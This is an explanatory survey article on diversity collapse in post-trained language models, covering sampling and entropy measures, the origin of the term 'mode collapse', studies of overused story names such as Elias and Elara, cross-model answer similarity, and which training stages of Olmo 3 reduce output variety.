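# Diversity collapse in text generated by aligned language models

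## Post-training and what it means for generated text to be diverse

Diversity collapse is a loss of variety in what a language model writes. It appears when developers turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers requests, and many papers call it mode collapse. An assistant asked five times for a joke about coffee may say each time that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. This example comes from *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on prompting models for more varied answers. The repetition doesn't matter to someone who wants one joke, but it matters a good deal to a researcher who uses a model's answers in place of a survey, or to a developer who generates ten thousand texts to train another model.

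### How a language model draws a text

A language model defines a probability distribution over texts. It generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the request and the answer so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. A program samples one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the answer, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Asking the same question twice therefore draws two samples from the same distribution, and how much the answers differ depends on how spread out that distribution is.

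Suppose that a model, asked for a short story, picks a sea voyage with probability 40%, a murder with 30%, a family quarrel with 20% and a talking fox with 10%. For simplicity, suppose also that a single token determines the topic. Users can change these probabilities with two settings, temperature and top-p. Temperature, written T, divides the model's scores before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%, and at T = 2 they flatten to roughly 33%, 28%, 23% and 16%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p, and discards the rest. With p = 0.8, this removes the talking fox and divides its 10% among the other three topics.

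How varied is this storyteller? Counting topics gives four, but it would also give four for a model that wrote sea voyages 97% of the time and each of the others 1%. Entropy takes the shares into account:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 1.28

The effective number of topics is the exponential of the entropy, here e^1.28 ≈ 3.6, so the storyteller is as varied as one that chose evenly among 3.6 topics. Four equally common topics would give 4, a single topic would give 1, and the model with 97% of its stories on one topic gives 1.2.

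A related measure, the inverse Simpson index, is the reciprocal of the chance that two independent draws pick the same topic. For the storyteller, that chance is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the index is 3.3. It also expresses diversity as a number of equally common choices, but gives rare topics less weight.

### From base model to assistant

A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Olmo 3 is a family of models whose developers release the model at every stage of training, and the main collection for its 7-billion-parameter version contained 6 trillion tokens. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to follow instructions. Given the line "Write a story about a storm", it may write the story or continue with a list of more school exercises.

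Post-training, also called alignment, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on requests paired with good answers, raising the probability of each token in those answers. People wrote the early examples, but now other models often write them. The reasoning variant of Olmo 3 was trained at this stage on about 2.3 million examples, all generated by two other models.

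The next stage, preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to the same request, with a judgement of which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements. They then have the language model write answers and raise the probability of those that the reward model scores highly. A KL penalty, which grows as the model's distribution departs from that of a fixed reference model (usually the SFT model), discourages large changes. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of pairs, without a separate reward model.

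Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with a program, so the reward does not depend on anyone's taste. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem, the program checks the result, and training reinforces the attempts that pass.

All of these methods deliberately narrow a model's output distribution. According to *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), they aim to make desirable behaviour reliable and undesirable behaviour rare, but the same training can also make legitimate alternatives less likely.

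### The definition and its parts

An assistant's diversity has collapsed to the extent that its set of answers scores lower on a measure of variety than a set from the base model it was made from. For this comparison, both models get the same prompts and generate the same number of answers at the same sampling settings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses essentially this definition.

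Sampling settings can reduce the diversity of generated text without any further training. Karouzos and colleagues drew all their answers at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95, although the Olmo 3 base model's developers recommend T = 1. Applying T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95 to the four-topic storyteller removes the fox topic and lowers the effective number of topics from 3.6 to 2.7. Comparing a base model at one temperature with an assistant at another would mostly measure the effect of temperature.

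*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares a model with the population it should represent rather than with its base model. It divides the model's chance of giving two matching answers by the population's chance. A ratio above 1 indicates collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion. If human writers chose evenly among the four topics, their chance would be 0.25, and the storyteller, at 0.30, would have a ratio of 1.2 and count as slightly collapsed before any alignment. When four small instruction-tuned models were compared with real survey respondents, three had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the same four ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some were more varied than the human programmers.

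Variety can also mean variety among answers to one prompt or variety across prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, gave the two ideas formulas. Let D be any measure of the variety in a set of texts, and let Oᵢ be the set of K answers to prompt i, for N prompts:

per-prompt diversity = (1/N) Σ D(Oᵢ)

across-prompt diversity = D(the first answer from each of O₁, …, O_N)

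The study used 500 prompts and 16 answers to each. A model that writes a different story for each prompt, but repeats that story whenever it gets the same prompt, scores badly on the per-prompt measure and well on the across-prompt one. The opposite problem is a model that gives similar answers to every prompt. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, describes such a case. According to Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, a team there once trained a model too hard to produce positive sentiment, and the model then steered every piece of fiction it was given to a wedding party.

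Generated texts can vary in wording, meaning, or topic. Four stories in which an old captain forgives his brother, each told in different words, have high lexical diversity but low semantic diversity. Conversely, "The captain forgave his brother" and "The captain never forgave his brother" share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings. Topical diversity is coarser than either lexical or semantic diversity. Four sea stories with unrelated plots differ in meaning but share a topic.

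Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can move in opposite directions. When Karouzos and colleagues had the reasoning variant of Olmo 3 write stories, its stories scored 0.80 for distinct word sequences, compared with 0.23 for the base model. For differences in meaning, they scored 0.20, compared with 0.54. Someone who measured only word sequences would have concluded that post-training made the stories more varied.

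### Other things called collapse

Model collapse is a different process from diversity collapse, despite the similar name. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe it as occurring over generations of models, each trained on text generated by the previous one. Early on, the rare parts of the original distribution disappear. Later, the distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less spread.

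In the example with four topics, if we draw ten stories from the storyteller, there is a 35% chance that none has a fox in it. If none does, a successor that learned perfectly from those ten would never write about foxes, and neither would any model trained on the successor. Topics are lost by chance in this process, and the losses accumulate over rounds of copying, whereas diversity collapse needs only one round of post-training and no copying.

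The literature does not consistently distinguish "mode collapse" from "model collapse". One workshop paper has circulated as both *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* and *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. An appendix to *Context Collapse* (2026) lists eight definitions of model collapse that an earlier survey found in use. One of them, the loss or blurring of peaks in the real data, is sometimes called "mode collapse".

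Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, also extend the term "mode collapse" to a text that gets stuck repeating itself. This is a fault within one text, which is different from a model producing the same story many times. If the story is well made, no copy contains a loop, and someone who read only one copy would notice nothing wrong.

Finally, different models may give the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied answers to real open-ended requests from users. They found both this similarity across models and repetition within single models, and distinguished between them. In principle, the two can occur separately. If one assistant wrote only stories about sea voyages and another only stories about murders, each would have collapsed, but they would not resemble each other.

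### When narrowing is a fault

The definition covers any narrowing of a distribution, whether or not the narrowing is a problem. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that this depends on the task. They sort requests into eight types by what would count as a useful difference between two answers. Questions with one correct answer allow no useful difference. For a math problem, a useful difference is a different method, and for creative writing it is a different plot, setting or tone.

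"Name a US state" has fifty correct answers. *Verbalized Sampling* uses the request to test whether models over-produce California and neglect Wyoming. If an assistant answers "California" more often than its base model did, at the expense of other states, this fits the definition of diversity collapse even though every answer is correct. It is not obviously a fault, because the request does not ask for a random state and a person who makes it once loses nothing. It is more clearly a fault when the request is to roll an imaginary die, since the request itself determines the right distribution, or when a developer samples a thousand states and wants variety.

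The raw measure counts wrong answers as diversity. On a standard set of school word problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model was right in 56% of attempts and the reasoning variant in 93%. Suppose the base model gets one problem right 56% of the time and splits the other 44% evenly among four wrong numbers. The effective number of its answers is then about 3.7, which makes it slightly more diverse than the storyteller, but nearly all of that diversity is error that the training is meant to remove.

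Karouzos and colleagues measure semantic diversity over all answers and over correct answers only. Only a loss of diversity among correct answers might be a problem. On a test of instructions with checkable constraints, 83% of the fall in diversity remained when they looked only at correct answers. On a set of short programming tasks, 38% remained.

Almost any competent poem satisfies a request for a poem, so this is where narrowing comes closest to being a plain fault. Even so, the narrowness may reflect habit rather than inability. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) draws on about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. The poems were often repetitive for common forms and subjects, but for rare or unusual requests their variety approached that of human poets. The authors conclude that models avoid variety they are capable of, and call this laziness.

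Dierking and colleagues similarly distinguish default collapse, where a model favours one perspective unless told otherwise, from a loss of steerability, where instructions to do otherwise stop working. A model can have the first defect without the second. For example, an assistant that suggests a meat dish by default does little harm if it switches on learning that the user is vegan. But when the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side of questions about cultural values, both defects worsened as training went on. This training was deliberately one-sided, unlike the mixture that produces a commercial assistant, so the experiments show that the two defects can occur together, but not how often they do.

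### Where the term came from

The term "mode collapse" was already used for generative adversarial networks, an older kind of model, mostly for images, that tended to produce the same few types of picture. A mode is a peak of a distribution. Janus applied the term to language models in the 2022 post, after noticing that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered "are bugs real?" every time with nearly the same paragraph about there being no one answer. The model often gave a single next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model, davinci, spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

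Raising the temperature did not undo this. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it strayed far from the stock reply. Janus took this as evidence that post-training had done something more complicated than lower the temperature.

The post originally attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Janus then learned from several sources that text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF, and added a correction at the top. A March 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that the effect was stronger in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated samples, than in RLHF models. It also described cases where RLHF models had higher entropy than base models.

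Outsiders did not know how OpenAI had trained its commercial model, so forum posts about it could not settle the matter. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues trained their own models, starting from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, to summarize Reddit posts. Earlier studies had found that RLHF reduced variety in particular settings, but had measured it only by word overlap. Kirk and colleagues found that the RLHF model had much lower per-prompt diversity than the SFT model, in both wording and meaning, and slightly lower diversity across prompts. A third measure, which counts contradictions between answers, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, which Kirk and colleagues suggest may be because their metrics suit short texts. Because the study compared two stages of post-training, it does not show how much variety SFT had already removed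 from the base model.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) took measurements after each step of a controlled pipeline. It measured the spread of the model's next-token predictions separately from the variety of the finished texts, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Texts can vary even when most next-token predictions have little spread. For example, a model that is uncertain only about the token that selects one of four topics, and certain of every token after it, has very little uncertainty per token on average but still writes four different stories.

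## Topics, names and phrases that models produce too often

### Text from an almost empty prompt

To find out which topics models favour, Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, wrote 36 openings that name no subject, six in each of six styles. Among them are "Actually,", "Let's think step by step.", "I want to talk about something.", "This article presents" and a lone question mark. The researchers left out the chat template (the role markers and special tokens that normally surround a user's message). A model that receives "Let's think step by step." with the template tends to ask what the user would like to think about, whereas without the template it continues the text.

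The researchers sampled 16 open-weight models from the GPT-OSS (OpenAI), DeepSeek, Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) families. Each model wrote 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens at a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9, for a total of 256,000 texts. About 7% of the texts got stuck repeating a phrase, and the researchers cut these off where the loop began. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, then labeled every text with a category, such as mathematics, and a subcategory, such as topology.

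The model families differed considerably in how often they wrote about each topic. GPT-OSS wrote about programming in 27.1% of its texts and mathematics in 24.6%, while the two subjects combined made up 22.7% of Qwen's texts and 19.9% of DeepSeek's. Llama's largest category was literature, at 9.1%, followed by psychology at 7.6% and philosophy at 6.7%. Religious text made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's output, 2.6% of Qwen's, 1.9% of Llama's and almost none of GPT-OSS's. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions with answer options. Within programming, GPT-OSS favoured algorithm design, Llama and Qwen favoured Python, and DeepSeek favoured Fortran.

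These shares put bounds on the inverse Simpson index. Counting only GPT-OSS's two largest categories, the chance that two of its texts share a category is at least 0.271² + 0.246² ≈ 0.134. Its index is therefore at most 7.5, the value for 7.5 equally common topics. No category contains more than 9.1% of Llama's texts, so its chance of a match is at most 0.091 and its index is at least 11.

Because a model's labels for its own output may be unreliable, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabelled 32,768 of the texts. They agreed with GPT-OSS-120B's labels on 75% and 72% of them, respectively. All three labellers put more than half of GPT-OSS's texts under mathematics or programming. The openings affect the results more than the choice of labeller does. Openings like "This study analyzes" drew more medicine and biology, while "Let's think step by step." and similar openings drew mathematics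 and programming, as expected for a phrase that people commonly attach to mathematics problems. The exact percentages therefore depend on the mix of openings. The contrasts between model families don't depend on it in the same way, since every model got the same mix.

The study cannot show whether post-training narrowed the models' outputs, because it covered 16 post-trained models and none of their base models. GPT-OSS's base model might write just as much code. The outputs were still varied overall, since it took 123 categories, including archaeology, agriculture and fashion, to cover 98.6% of them. The study does show a skew toward some topics, but this skew is a poor guide to ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its texts, yet according to Kwon and Zou, it does not necessarily do worse than the other models on legal benchmarks.

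### Essays and sessions on any subject

A simple classifier could identify which family wrote one of these texts 80.4% of the time. The differences are much harder to see when someone explicitly invites an assistant to choose a subject. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, told 20 models from ten companies to write about anything they wanted, in any format and style, and collected 20 essays from each. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 essays (84%) as "contemplative". The next most common tones were "whimsical" (19 essays) and "lyrical" (17). Informational writing was rare, although it is most of what assistants produce in ordinary use.

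The topics were less concentrated than the tone. Memory was the most common, with 38 essays, followed by attention with 28 and then themes such as silence, stillness, imperfection and the ordinary. Memory's share was 9.5%, about the same as literature's share of Llama's texts in the previous experiment. These counts depend on how finely one divides the themes, and the labelling model had merged near-duplicates. Still, themes like silence, stillness and presence cover only a narrow range of what an essay could be about.

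Wang and colleagues also gave the same models "free time" on a fresh computer, with a command line and web access, for up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw Mandelbrot sets and run Conway's Game of Life, GPT-5.4 read astronomy news, and weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B struggled with the tools and quit early. The similarity between models' essays therefore does not extend to everything they do when left alone. However, each model still tended to repeat the same activities across runs.

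Models also preferred abstract reflection when they had to choose between tasks. The researchers derived 20 questions that might have prompted the free essays and paired them with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the derived questions to all nine categories of real ones. The study included no base models or human writers, so it is unclear whether post-training created this preference and whether people given the same invitation would also turn reflective.

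### Elias and the lighthouse

A prompt that asks for a story limits the form but leaves everything else open. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five versions of "Write a story" 1,000 times each to the 7-billion-parameter reasoning variant of Olmo 3 and to three small commercial models, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The resulting 20,000 stories averaged 640 words.

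One typical story, by Gemini, is about a man named Elias who has kept a lighthouse for forty years. The word "lighthouse" occurs in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1%, and "Elias" in 26.5%. The names Mara and Elara occur in 16.7% and 13.1%. More than half of Claude's stories are titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

To find the words that recur most, the researchers had another model extract the names, places and professions from every story. They kept words that at least half of the models used, ranked them by frequency, and cut the list where the counts drop off. This left 11 core words, at least one of which occurs in 88.3% of the stories. Besides the five already mentioned, the core words are "clockmaker", "baker", "fisherman", "librarian", "mayor" and "conductor". Adding 50 more words raises coverage to 98%.

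Hamilton and Mimno picked the words because they were common in these stories, so coverage alone is weak evidence of how unusual their frequency is. They therefore compared the words' frequency in the stories with their frequency in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and in Olmo 3's training data. Rates per million words make the comparison fair, because a novel is more than a hundred times as long as one of these stories and is therefore much more likely to mention a baker.

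| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in web data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| baker | 161 | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in the novels, and "lighthouse" about 550 times. "Baker" is only 8 times as frequent, so the degree of overuse varies widely among the 11 words. A short story about one man repeats his name more often per page than a novel with a large cast, which inflates the ratios somewhat. The effect cannot be large, because amateur stories from Reddit are also short and had rates similar to the novels'.

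### The search through Olmo 3's data

Olmo 3 is the only one of the four models whose training data outsiders can inspect. Hamilton and Mimno first looked at the 3.89 billion documents used for its initial training, where the core words were about as rare as in novels. To check whether non-fiction was lowering the rates, they trained a classifier to pick out fiction. In the fiction alone, some of the rates roughly doubled but were still far below those in the generated stories.

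They then turned to post-training, whose data contained 78,958 stories. Only 3,053 of these, just under 4%, include any core word. Because the list contains ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor", the number of stories that actually resemble the one about Elias must be smaller still. The share rises from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Stories | With a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
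| Preference optimization (DPO) | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

Most of the stories derive from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of these stories contain a core word. The share is 20.4% in a much smaller dataset built to train models to follow several constraints at once.

The words are rare in novels, in web text and in the post-training stories, yet they dominate what the model writes. The most common post-training stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, some of it crude or pornographic. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that alignment teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would favour harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers, but they did not test this.

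The names and the setting may also need different explanations. "Elias" is 20 times as frequent in the post-training stories as in novels, and "Elara" is more frequent in them than anywhere else except the generated stories, so training could have amplified a bias already in the data. This seems less likely for "lighthouse", which is barely twice as frequent in the post-training stories as in novels and would have had to rise from 10 occurrences per million words there to 3,005 in the generated stories.

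Hamilton and Mimno counted words but did not retrain Olmo 3 without the 3,053 stories to see whether Elias disappeared. The later character-name study discussed below therefore overstates their work when it describes it as tracing the pattern end to end to its source documents. In the preference pairs, they counted only the accepted answers, but DPO raises the probability of accepted answers relative to rejected ones, so a word's effect depends on how often it occurs in both. Other models also wrote many of Olmo 3's training examples. If the name Elias came from those models, its origin in them would still need explaining, and their developers have not released the data.

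### The same names in four languages

Elias and Elara also turn up under more demanding instructions. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given pictograms in order. The study's main purpose was to compare remedies, but it also measured the models' output without them.

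The chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name averaged 7.3%, the same as if the model used about 14 names equally often. It was 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, equivalent to about five names, and 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano, equivalent to about 26. On average, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters.

Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages, but on average two languages' lists of the 50 most common names share only about nine. Popularity among real parents does not explain these names. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the generated top five with official registers of given names, they found no overlap in English, Spanish or German. In French, Leo came first in both, but it accounted for 16.6% of generated characters and 0.7% of births.

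Models seem to settle on a few names even when their usual ones are forbidden. When the researchers told each model not to use its 20 most common names, the chance of a match fell to under 2%. But Google's Gemma 3 27B switched to Hemlock, and a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to avoid stock phrases switched to Fitzwilliam. In English, the share of characters with a name that appears in the US register fell from 52% to 20%. Llama 3.3 70B had named characters in only 12% of its stories, otherwise using descriptions such as "the detective", but it began naming them when given a list of forbidden names, using Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times.

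In four model families with both an ordinary variant and one that reasons before answering, the reasoning variant repeated names slightly more often.

Models also agree to some extent on which names they prefer when choosing between two. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two common American names, two numbers or two invented cities. Four of the five chose a name beginning with a vowel over one beginning with a consonant about three times out of four. All five preferred larger numbers, and three clearly preferred primes. Elias and Elara fit these patterns, as does 97, the "random" number that text-davinci-002 favoured in 2022, which is prime and close to the top of its range. However, Blumer and colleagues did not test whether the same preferences apply when a model has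 to come up with a name or number itself, which is a different task from choosing between two.

### Stock phrases and sentence patterns

Names are convenient to study because a program can pick them out and count them. The same models also reuse phrases. Mozo Quesada and colleagues use Paech and colleagues' definition of "slop" as phrasing that is orders of magnitude more frequent in model output than in human text. Its four kinds are character names, sensory clichés such as "a shimmer of light", intensifiers such as "profoundly", and formulaic constructions such as "It's not X, it's Y". The last kind is a template whose words change, so a count of repeated word sequences will miss much of its repetition, although it will catch every use of a fixed phrase like "a shimmer of light".

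Jiang and colleagues found long stretches of identical wording in the answers that models from different companies gave to real requests. Asked for a short description of a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave the identical answer "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." This second match is less striking because both models come from the same developer.

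Models can produce the stock courtesies of a chat assistant even when they have no chat template or particular task. In Kwon and Zou's experiment, which provided neither, the looping texts often repeated such phrases. At least one of "feel free to", "thank", "best regards" and "let me know" occurred in 27.8% of Qwen's loops and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, but in only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Loops are a small and unrepresentative part of the output.

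### Similar answers within and between models

Counting names or phrases can't detect when two answers make the same point in different words. Jiang and colleagues tried to capture this similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent texts. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 if the model represents the texts as similar and close to 0 if it represents them as unrelated.

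One study extracted 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat conversations and selected 100 for its main experiments. It tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, sampling 50 answers from each model to each request at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The average similarity among a single model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's qwen-max reached 0.82, which means their answers were about as similar to each other as answers from a single model often are.

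The researchers also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and took the 50 that were most alike. On average, these 50 came from about eight models, though they should all have come from one if every model had its own distinctive way of answering.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study had no suitable baseline. It used the similarity of answers to different requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher, since they share a subject and usually a format. The count of eight models has a similar problem. They estimate that the 50 answers would come from about 22 models if it made no difference which model wrote each one, and the observed count of eight is closer to one than to 22.

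Schaeffer and colleagues also made a stricter comparison, using responses that the original researchers had shared. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% or 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how ideas were judged to be different. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of pairs in general exceeded 0.8, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the excess is real but much smaller than it first looked. The ratio may be imprecise, because the heat maps in the original study appear to count averages per request rather than individual pairs.

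The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted the answers in two dimensions, where they seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In a revised version of the paper, they more cautiously describe two visually prominent regions. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 mostly newer models and had Claude Fable 5 record what each of the 750 answers compared time to. Of these answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some answers gave several metaphors. In 2,150 of the original study's answers, from 43 open-weight models, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to a weaver.

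One metaphor therefore dominates, alongside many rare ones. This corrects the description, but the answers still vary little. Among the newer models' answers that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, below the 2 that two equal clusters would give. Time seems to be an unusually bad case. Measured by similarity within each model, it was the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which also included love, silence and the Internet. Averaged over all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

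The chat template also affects which metaphors models produce. Kwon and Zou gave 14 models the same request with and without it. The answers were mostly about rivers and weavers with the template, but were more varied without it and included mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows. Kwon and Zou judged this from a plot and examples rather than counts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result does indicate that these models can produce the rarer metaphors but tend not to when acting as assistants.

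Models show little sign of improvement between the two studies. The 15 models tested by Schaeffer and colleagues, which ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average within-model similarity of 0.805 on metaphors, in line with the figures from 2025. Because this average covers both old and new models, it could hide progress in the newest. Larger models may not do better either. Hamilton and Mimno used small models to save money, and remark that larger ones from the same families write similar stories, though they give no figures. The strongest models in any of these experiments are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more capable ones have come out since.

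None of the experiments on metaphors or open-ended requests includes human answers to the same prompts. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and many might well do so again if asked for a metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to answer three prompts, but they discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

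## The training stages at which diversity falls

The finished assistants that write about Elias and his lighthouse reflect the combined effects of every training stage. To separate these effects, researchers save a copy of the model after each stage and sample from all the copies. They have done this since 2023, and at least one study has attributed the drop in diversity to each stage.

Kirk and colleagues compared an RLHF model with the SFT model it came from, so their result implicated training on rewards in the loss of diversity. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also placed the loss at the reward step for creative tasks, while a study of story generation by Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest fall at DPO. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, attributed the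 loss to SFT, as did *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) is about a collapse during reinforcement learning.

Other researchers compared base models directly with the assistants made from them. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, found less conceptual diversity in aligned models than in their base counterparts. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that base models did better at tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, examined the models' probabilities and found that alignment reduces the "branching factor", the effective number of plausible next steps at each point in a text.

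Comparisons like these treat SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning as one step. The prompt format may also differ, because an assistant normally receives its prompt inside a chat template and a base model does not. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) argue that the template itself reduces diversity.

### Three routes from one base model

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of diversity through Olmo 3, whose developers trained one 7-billion-parameter base model along three routes. The Think route produces a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated the SFT examples for this route. The developers then used about 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and about 105,000 prompts for RLVR.

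The Instruct route produces an assistant that answers directly. It has the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples leave out the reasoning and come from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. On the RL-Zero route, the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning to the base model. They made six versions, which differ in rewards and training length.

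The researchers gave all 13 models the same 15 tasks. Three involve summarizing, three programming, four reasoning, two following instructions, one writing stories, and two responding to requests to which people with different values might want different answers. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. After deleting any visible reasoning, the researchers computed an embedding of each answer and averaged the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) over the 120 possible pairs of answers to each prompt. The base model averaged 0.32, Think 0.12 and Instruct 0.11. Expressed as an effective number, the base model's 16 answers were equivalent to about 3.4 entirely different ones, compared with about 1.8 for both Think and Instruct.

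The table shows how much each stage changed this semantic diversity, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Task | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
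| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | +6 | −9 | −63 | −3 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |

Think finished with 38% of the base model's diversity and Instruct with 34%. RL-Zero kept 93%.

Almost all of Think's average loss of diversity came at SFT, while a good part of Instruct's came at DPO. But the pattern varied greatly between tasks. For stories and contested questions, SFT caused by far the largest loss on both routes. The routes differed mainly on tasks such as summarizing news or predicting what a program will print, where Instruct kept most of its diversity through SFT and lost it at DPO. Instruct lost more than Think at SFT on two of the 15 tasks (IFEval and WildBench), although Karouzos and colleagues describe Think's greater loss at that stage as uniform across tasks.

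### The case for blaming the data

SFT removed 62% of the variety on the Think route and 38% on the Instruct route, while DPO removed 4% and 23%. Each stage would remove about the same amount on both routes if the algorithm alone determined the loss, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, especially the two teacher models that generated Think's examples. A model trained on millions of answers from two teachers with similar habits learns those habits, however varied the questions are. Think therefore has little variety left to lose when DPO begins, while Instruct still has some.

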